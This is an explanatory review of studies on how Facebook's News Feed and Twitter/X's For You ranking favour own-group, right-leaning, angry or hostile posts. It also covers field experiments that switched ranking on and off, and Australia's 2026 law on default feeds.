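| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| US, weighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
| India | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

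A gap of 1.2 slots out of 60 is small, but so was the effect of users' stated interest. In the US, one standard deviation more of stated interest moved a post up by only 1.7 slots. For American users, own-group posts were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top ten, where the average chance was 18%. Users gave own-group and out-group posts almost the same ratings.

The paper also examines whether the double penalty occurs on Facebook. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of the posts they had recently reacted to or commented on. This increase is weak evidence of a second penalty because the percentages may not share a denominator. The paper also reports that 60% of all the recorded posts from people were own-group, about the same as the share among interactions.

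### Is haste the cause?

Agan and colleagues surveyed 300 people to check that users think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Respondents said they did, by a modest 0.22 SD on a combined index.

Another difference between the two products is that News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, and Facebook's 2018 formula gave more points to interactions between people who were close. If users' closest friends tend to share their race, a feed that favours close friends will favour own-group posts even if it learns nothing from snap judgements. The researchers tested one version of this explanation, that the gap came from relatives' posts. In a subset of 120 users, the gap among posts from non-relatives was still 1.16 slots. The researchers had also asked these users how well they knew each poster, but the published check only separates relatives from everyone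 else.

The audits could also have missed bias in People You May Know, because they measured the order of the first 60 suggestions and not how Facebook chose those 60. In the US, suggested out-group members had 24.4 mutual friends on average, compared with 21.9 for own-group members. This is consistent with out-group members needing more mutual friends to be suggested at all, though in India suggested own-group members had more.

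The main American sample has enough statistical power to rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 slots in friend suggestions (People You May Know), but low power is a problem elsewhere. After weighting, the American interval for friend suggestions is wide enough to include the News Feed estimate. The theory concerns the difference between the two products, and in a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, that difference is clear only in the unweighted American data. The paper describes the weighted results as similar to the originals, which is true for News Feed but not for friend suggestions.

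Users may also have rated out-group posts generously because an interviewer was watching. The authors reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that hiding a bias would have meant keeping a running tally over 60 posts, but users could have rated each out-group post a little generously without one. They also argue that politeness should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too. This argument is weak, because users rated those suggestions for familiarity, which is a matter of fact.

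The size of the gap is a better reason to doubt that politeness explains all of it. Users would have had to overrate out-group posts by about 0.7 SD, or more than a point on the seven-point scale, which is a lot unless the ratings were very noisy.

### Learning from deliberate behaviour

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to actions that people think about first. In the model, with utility at 1, moving from a hasty signal with a bias of 0.4 to a more deliberate one with a bias of 0.1 cuts the gap in click rates from 8.5 percentage points to 2. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) concede in *The Inversion Problem* that this does not remove the gap. A platform could also measure how bias falls as actions become more deliberate, then project the trend to fully deliberate choice. But that projection needs a mathematical model of whether the decline speeds up or levels off, and psychology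 mostly describes only the direction of such changes.

Agan and colleagues also suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, finding the kinds of post for which clicks differ from those answers, and using the differences to correct everyone's rankings. They argue that this would work without anyone specifying the groups in advance. *The Inversion Problem*, which has two of the same authors, however, recommends that any attempt to remove the bias from News Feed include collecting the race or religion of the friend who posted. Some users would surely object to this more than to the bias itself.

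Deliberate actions can also be poor guides to what is good for people. Writing a comment takes more thought than tapping "like", yet Facebook's 2018 formula, which gave comments heavy weight, rewarded arguments, and the audits still found a racial gap two years later. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) write that relying on survey answers alone is also flawed, because people often cannot explain their own preferences. The paper recommends using both survey answers and behaviour.

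In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders favour reactive behaviour because it is easier to predict, but does not test whether this produces bias between groups. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a related remedy, recommending news articles based on what people would ideally like to read. People chose the recommended article less often, 40% of the time against 52%, but felt better off after reading it. The experiment did not measure bias between groups.

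The closest test of the remedy's effect on groups is in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users which posts they wanted to see and simulated a feed ranked by the answers. This feed, however, contained fewer posts from the user's political out-group than Twitter's own ranking did. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

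Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own party even after reflection, in which case encouraging them to deliberate will not help. The analysis was exploratory and ranked only about 20 posts per user, roughly half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm, so civil posts from the other party may have been scarce. It also doesn't show what would happen with race and religion. Facebook could find out by training News Feed on more deliberate signals for a random group of users and measuring the gap again.

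## What the For You feed on Twitter and X amplifies

Milli and colleagues studied posts from Twitter's ranked feed. Several other teams have also audited this feed, using data from 2020 to 2024. During those years Elon Musk bought the company, renamed it X and published part of its ranking code. A finding that appears both before and after these changes probably does not depend on one owner or one set of ranking weights.

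### Twitter's own control group

When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed as a control group. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Hardt and colleagues studied whose politics the ranking favoured by comparing this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. The researchers worked at Twitter or consulted for it.

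Their measure counts people. A tweet reaches someone if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. For any set of tweets on a given day:

amplification = (R ÷ 4C − 1) × 100%

Here R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets, and C is the same count for the chronological group. The 4 corrects for the difference in group size. The paper also adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose 8,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the chronological group see a party's tweets. Amplification is then 8,000 ÷ 4,000 − 1, or 100%, so someone with the ranked feed is twice as likely to see a tweet from the party. If only 3,000 people in the ranked group had seen the tweets, amplification would be −25%.

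The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Every major party reached more people through the ranked feed. The main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the UK, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed the UK but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

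However, when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose Red and Blue have two politicians each, and in the chronological feed both politicians in a party reach the same 100 people. The ranked feed doubles every politician's audience to 200. If Red's two politicians still share an audience, Red reaches 200 people and its amplification is 100%. If Blue's two now reach entirely different people, Blue reaches 400 and its amplification is 300%. The party figures therefore count how many people see at least one of a party's tweets, regardless of how many each person sees.

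The results for American news were weaker and depended on which company's ratings of the outlets were used, AllSides's or Ad Fontes Media's. With AllSides's ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and articles from the partisan right gained marginally more than those from the partisan left, which gained 12%. With Ad Fontes's ratings, the partisan left gained relatively little (10.5%), and most other differences were small. The two companies disagree most about left-leaning outlets, which Ad Fontes tends to rate as more neutral than AllSides does.

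Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right gained more. They suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, but they did not test this. Their design also compares two whole products, not just two ways of ordering the same tweets. The ranked feed included some tweets from strangers, such as tweets liked by accounts the user followed, so part of every party's gain may come from a larger pool of tweets. Ranking also affected the chronological group indirectly, because its members saw retweets by people with ranked feeds. The researchers expect this to shrink the differences, which would make their figures underestimates.

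### Anger and hostility in early 2023

Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, less than four months after Musk bought Twitter. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, and the researchers fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. They were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left.

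The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity in posts | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
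| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political posts | −0.18 |

The standard deviations measure how much users' average scores differ from one another. Posts hostile to the other political side made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked feed, a rise of about 36%. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the posts.

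Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey, in response to single posts from the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests its rankings for their ability to bring users back. A 2023 experiment on X users, which the next section covers, tested whether the feed changes their political attitudes.

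Users wanted the political posts in the ranked feed only slightly less than those in the chronological feed. On a scale from −1 (did not want to see such posts) to 1 (did), political posts averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological one. Users still wanted most of the political posts that Twitter chose for them. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so users' revealed preferences differed from their stated ones.

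The researchers built the simulated feed described earlier by ranking posts by each user's answers (yes, indifferent or no), keeping the top ten and breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it also had fewer posts from the other side. It made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

The researchers avoided much of this drawback by breaking ties in favor of posts without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more posts from their own side. Ties are common with only three possible scores, and users said yes to at least half of the posts on average, so the tie-break could affect many posts. A platform choosing from thousands of posts would have even more tied posts to choose from, though it would have to predict users' answers rather than ask about every post.

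### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to try to explain the right's advantage. To correct for the left-leaning sample, they matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They then counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed.

Right-leaning accounts gained viewers in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost them, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Musk gained the most, rising from 94 viewers to 179. News organisations lost many viewers, with the Associated Press falling from 52 to 12 and The New York Times from 56 to 23.

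The researchers next ran a regression on 2,667 accounts. An account gained more viewers if Musk had replied to or retweeted it since buying Twitter, and if more of its posts were "agitating" (likely to stir up conflict). Both factors favoured right-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and with only 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected. Accounts that often posted links lost viewers, which may explain some of the news organisations' losses.

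With these factors held constant, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts gained because of their behavior and Musk's attention, and that their politics itself may not have mattered. But left-leaning accounts still lost viewers relative to neutral ones in the same regression, so the controls did not explain the left's disadvantage. Amplification could also have drawn Musk's attention rather than resulted from it, since he presumably replied to accounts that his own feed was already showing him.

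In the same regression, accounts that paid for Twitter Blue had no detectable advantage over unverified ones, even though the code Twitter released weeks later included a multiplier for subscribers.

### Replies and clashing values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the cause in users' own behaviour. This study, mentioned earlier, covered 715 X users and 19 values, with data from September and October 2024. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to reflect the users' values. But the values in the posts that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' values overall, and the misalignment was worse for Democrats.

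The researchers' explanation centres on replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted posts, and the feed showed them more similar ones. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but replies were how people engaged with posts that clashed with their values. If the ranking weights replies heavily, a user who argues with a post will get more posts like it. Stanford HAI wrote that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which overstates the finding if the pattern holds only for replies.

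The study was observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch. People can reply only to posts they see, so if X showed Democrats a lot of clashing posts for some other reason, their replies would go to clashing posts even if the ranking ignored replies. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to answer posts they dislike. Researchers could test this better by asking a random half of users to stop replying to clashing posts and comparing the two groups' feeds a few weeks later.

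Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the article with a claim that supports the researchers' explanation. Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", the part of the model that estimates whether a user will reply. X had recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Facebook's 2018 formula also favoured interactions between friends, but much less strongly.

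If Bier is right, this is better evidence on the cause than any correlation, because X changed one input and the output changed. But Bier did not say how X defined or counted ragebait. The change would also do nothing about ragebait posted by a user's friends.

### Artificial users after the 2024 election

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* ran 1,120 sock puppets controlled by GPT-4o on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The accounts played 14 characters, whose demographics and politics came from census and survey data. Each account was scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on For You and half on Following, the chronological feed. The model read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

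The study measures amplification by shares of posts, not by the number of people reached. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following | Amplification, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
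| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase in the "all agents" column, but the absolute change was small, from about 4 in every 100 posts to between 5 and 6. Political posts rose from 38 to 43 in every 100. The estimated percentage increase for toxic posts is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 14% to 70%.

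For You gave both left-leaning and right-leaning agents more right-leaning posts, which a system that simply shows people what they agree with would not do. It also gave right-leaning agents fewer left-leaning posts. Only the left-leaning agents got extra toxicity.

The agents could not reply to anything, yet left-leaning agents still got more right-leaning and toxic posts. This complicates the explanation based on replies, because it shows that users' own replies are not necessary for the mismatch. Other people's replies may still matter, because they also shape the predictions.

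The chronological baseline in this study is flawed because the agents chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so another of X's recommenders had already shaped the Following feed. Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in that feed, and by three to one in For You. Amplification measures only the change between these ratios, so it misses any tilt the suggestions introduced. All the accounts were also new, and the study measured political content at an unusual time, just after the right had won an election.

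The researchers also varied the age, gender and location that X could see while keeping each character's behaviour the same. On average, this made almost no difference. Among 252 effects for particular characters, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Because these effects pointed in different directions, an audit that reports only averages would miss any such differences.

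*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another sock-puppet study from the same election, found that left-leaning puppets saw left-leaning accounts amplified and right-leaning accounts reduced, while right-leaning puppets saw the reverse. This is compatible with the finding that both sides got more right-leaning posts, because the study compared each group with politically balanced puppets that also had X's ranked feed. If X had boosted right-leaning posts for everybody, the boost would have appeared in the baseline too and cancelled out.

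### Unreliable sources in a rebuilt algorithm

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, simulated X's feed by rebuilding a simplified version of its 2023 ranking, which predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They ran it on posts from a collection of 40 million about the 2024 election. They labelled posts by the websites linked in them, using a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets, but could label only 2.2% of posts this way.

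On X, posts linking to unreliable sources received on average only a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream outlets. Li and Gao claim that the unreliable sources' posts still get more exposure than they would if replies were a requirement. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes that unreliable sources received, compared with 46% for mainstream ones. Because the ranking score is a sum, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for missing replies.

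Li and Gao propose such a requirement, in the form of a gate on the score:

gated score = score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/k))

Here s is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, and one far below it keeps almost nothing. In the simulation, a threshold of 2 cut the unreliable sources' share of exposure by about 8% of its original size. Li and Gao describe this as narrowing a gap, but mainstream sources were already ahead and the gate extends their lead.

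Adjusting the weights worked badly, as 74% of 2,083 alternative sets shifted exposure towards unreliable sources. The weights that X published in August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, did not significantly change the balance.

The gate does not detect falsehood. Li and Gao examined 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks, and nearly all of the notes called the post misleading. The gate would demote these posts slightly less than similar posts without notes, because they relied less on likes and reposts.

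A more serious objection is that the gate would let ragebait through, because it opens for posts likely to draw replies. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because writing one takes effort. But in Epstein and colleagues' study, users replied to fight with posts that offended their values, and Facebook's heavy weight on comments had also rewarded quarrels. The simulation did not measure how hostile the resulting feed would be, so a platform that adopted the gate to reduce links to unreliable sites could end up with more arguments.

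### What recurs and what does not

The studies differ in when they collected data, what they compared and who labelled the content.

| Study | Data from | Comparison | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | April–August 2020 | Users with a chronological feed | Party membership; media raters |
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | Same user's chronological feed | Readers; GPT-4 |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | February 2023 | Same user's chronological feed | Politics of followers; a language model |
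| Epstein and colleagues | September–October 2024 | Same user's Following feed | 19 basic values |
| *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* | November 2024 | Same agent's Following feed | Software and a language model |
| Li and Gao | May–November 2024 | Same posts under other scoring rules | Reliability of linked sites |

Studies use different "chronological" baselines. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used a stricter one, comparing the posts a user saw from followed accounts with everything those accounts had published. If a group wrote 10% of the published posts and 15% of those the user saw, its amplification was 50%. This measures only the selection among followed accounts. The measures in the table's first five studies also include the effect of adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which for many users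 is most of what changes when they open For You.

An advantage for the right is the only finding here that appears under both owners. It shows up in legislators' reach in 2020, in accounts' audiences in early 2023 and in the posts shown to AI agents in late 2024. The cause may have changed. Musk's replies cannot explain the 2020 result, because he did not own Twitter then. Agitating posts could explain all three results, but Huszár and colleagues did not measure the tone of the 2020 tweets.

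The extra hostility appears in both 2023 and 2024, in similar amounts. There were 36% more posts attacking the other political side in Milli and colleagues' data, and 32% more polarising posts in the agents' feeds. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the agents' category also covered conflicts over religion, race and sex. Both figures date from after Musk's purchase, so they are not evidence of whether the earlier ranking also amplified hostility.

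Findings about official sources differ between studies. In 2020, ranking increased the reach of legislators from every major party and of links to most news outlets. By February 2023, government accounts and news organisations were losing viewers. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that the studies covered different countries and defined government accounts differently, so the ranking may have changed less than the results suggest.

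The evidence on echo chambers is mixed too. In February 2023, left-leaning and right-leaning users had more accounts in common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In November 2024, left-leaning agents again saw more from the other side in the ranked feed, but right-leaning agents saw less.

None of these audits cover the feed after X changed how it treats replies in 2026. Running the agents again would directly test Bier's claim, since a tenfold fall in ragebait should be easy to see in the figures for toxic and polarising posts.

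## Experiments that switched feed ranking on and off

Two large field experiments tested whether ranking changes people's opinions by moving users between ranked and chronological feeds. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, removing the ranking changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On X in 2023, removing the ranking also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved some of their opinions to the right.

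### Three months without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting American users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 presidential election, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The experiment was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics. The project recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

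The chronological group spent substantially less time on both platforms and was less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The project's announcement, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (University of Texas at Austin), called algorithms extremely influential in what people experienced on the platforms but reported that changing them did not sway political beliefs.

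Some of these changes could have cancelled each other out. A user who reads fewer insults but more dubious stories may end up with the same opinions as before, so the result does not show that either insults or dubious stories are harmless. The result also applies only to removing ranking. Stanford GSB quotes a warning that social media may still have created polarisation in the past.

Meta funded the research and supplied 12 co-authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to Courthouse News. Princeton SPIA (2023) adds that Meta could reject research questions and designs only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the company was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. These terms protected what the academics wrote, but Meta still changed the ranking during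 the trial.

### Emergency measures in the control group

Guess and colleagues ran their trial from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the trial to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

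Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. The emergency measures may account for part of that gap.

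A rough calculation suggests how much the measures affected the comparison. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, ordinary ranking would have produced 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. If they applied only from election day, for 51 of the 91 days, the figure is about 68. Either way, the ranked feed would still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the reduction would have been between 22% and 32% instead of 41%.

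The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing periods, without a control group of users whose ranking stayed the same, and because the two papers define "untrustworthy" differently. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew several measures around the start of December and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The improvement that Bagchi and colleagues found lasted until March, including weeks when some of the best-documented measures were off, so other measures or the news itself must have contributed.

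Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues object instead that the ranking system in the study changed partway through.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the one about attitudes. The measures probably widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds, and attitudes still did not change. But if the comparison had been with ordinary ranking, the chronological group would have received less extra misinformation to offset the drop in incivility, and some benefit might have appeared.

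Guess and colleagues also counted content as untrustworthy if it came from users with two or more reports against them, a measure that misses whatever nobody reported. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticizes a newer study on similar grounds. It cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the ones they flagged.

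### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did not need X's cooperation, because users could already choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. Of these, 76% were using For You, the default, and 24% Following. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a second survey about seven weeks later.

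The 4,965 people who finished the study were split into two experiments by the feed they started on, 1,206 on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. In each experiment, the researchers compared people who stayed on their starting feed with people who switched to the other one. The table gives percentages of users, except in the second row, which gives the average share of users' top priorities that Republicans also considered important.

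| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 |
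| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8 | 10.0 |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant.

These outcomes are the paper's own selection from a longer list, so its combined measures are a safer guide. The next table gives them in standard deviations. The intervals for the two null results in the middle column are calculated from the published P values.

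| Combined measure | Switching on (95% interval) | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 |
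| Low well-being | +0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | +0.01 |

The ranking changed people's views on certain issues but not which party they supported or how warmly they felt towards each side. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The audits of X also found an advantage for the right. The mix of sources changed much more, with posts from news organisations falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and posts from political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so seeing less news may have mattered as much as seeing more conservative posts.

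### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Dee, a hypothetical user, has always used the chronological feed, where 15 of every 100 posts come from conservative accounts. She switches to For You, which shows her posts from strangers, including some conservative activists. She likes a few of the activists' posts and follows them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, it includes the activists' posts, and 24 of every 100 posts now come from conservative accounts.

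Al switched to For You years ago and followed the same activists then. When the researchers move him to the chronological feed, he still gets 24 conservative posts in every 100, because that feed shows posts from the accounts he follows. Trials that switch ranking off therefore show little difference between Al and other long-standing users who follow the same people. Trials that switch it on do show a difference, because they measure Dee's new feed against her old one.

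Dee's numbers match an estimate in the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, using For You for seven weeks raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds by 9.0 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5), a relative increase of 60%. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

The difference between switching ranking on and switching it off could reconcile the two experiments. Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they took people off the ranked feeds they already had, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues when they did the same on X. Affective polarisation did not change in either experiment, so only the results on opinions about issues need reconciling. Nobody has yet tested the effect of switching ranking on for Facebook users.

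The evidence for the follow mechanism is also weak. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. Long-standing For You users were less likely to follow a conservative account (9.8%) than people who had used For You for seven weeks, despite having had much longer to find one. The two groups may have differed to begin with, since people who chose the chronological feed used X more often and more for news.

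Opinions may also last without reinforcement from the feed. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky does not need daily reminders to keep distrusting him, and seven weeks without ranking may be too short for the opinion to fade. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by randomly assigning half of the people who turn ranking off to also unfollow the accounts they discovered through For You. If those follows sustain the opinions, only that half should move back toward their earlier views.

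### How well the X result holds up

The estimates for switching ranking on are imprecise because the sample was smaller. The overall shift of 0.12 SD could plausibly be as small as 0.04 or as large as 0.21. The null result for switching ranking off is more precise, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, calculated from the published P value. This interval rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 shift, so the asymmetry is unlikely to result only from comparing a significant result with an insignificant one.

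About 85% of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of the people the extension could check were on the right feed. Participants who ignored their assignment would have made the groups more alike, which probably shrank the effects. About a fifth of participants dropped out, at nearly equal rates on the two feeds. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

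Seven combined measures were each tested in two directions, switching ranking on and switching it off, for a total of 14 tests. The P value for all attitudes together, meaning the probability of a result at least this large if ranking had no effect, is 0.004. This narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0036 set by the strictest common correction for 14 tests, but passes if only the seven switching-on tests are counted. The separate results for priorities and Trump miss both thresholds, so the evidence for an effect on attitudes depends on the overall index.

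Random assignment cannot show why the two starting groups responded differently, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, whiter and better educated. The results held when the groups were reweighted to match on such characteristics, but people who choose to turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways the surveys did not record, such as wanting more control.

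Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four academics, who all considered the work rigorous. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the study complements the Meta research. He argues that X's ranking favoured whatever drew attention, and that the most engaging political content happened to be conservative in that place and year. If so, the same kind of ranking could push opinion leftwards elsewhere. The experiment is consistent with both this explanation and deliberate favouritism, because it observed only the ranking's results.

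### What trials of individuals miss

Both experiments changed only the feeds of scattered volunteers, so participants with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by friends with ranked feeds, as did Twitter's own control group. Belén Laspra, another of the four academics, notes that journalists and politicians also carry content from X into newspapers and broadcasts, where it reaches people who have never opened the app. Any such influence reaches both groups in a trial, so comparing them does not reveal it.

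Trials this small also miss any effect on publishers, as the section on Facebook's 2018 formula explained. If a whole country switched to chronological feeds, publishers would gain more from posting ten times a day and less from provoking replies. A trial that changed the feeds of entire towns could detect effects between neighbours, but national publishers would probably still write for the larger audience elsewhere.

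Effects over years are even harder to measure. Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university, asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. Multiplying the seven-week effect would be a mistake, because in the first table, people who had just switched to For You gave roughly the same answers about priorities, Trump and Zelensky as those who had used it all along. If the groups are comparable, most of the change happens early.

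### Australia's choice of feeds

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which gives the government power to make platforms offer a choice of default feed. Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells had announced the plan in September in *My feed, My Way*. They promised that new and existing users would receive a notification letting them keep personalised recommendations or have the app open on posts from the friends and creators they follow. Wells said the choice would be for users over 16 and that platforms would have to respect it.

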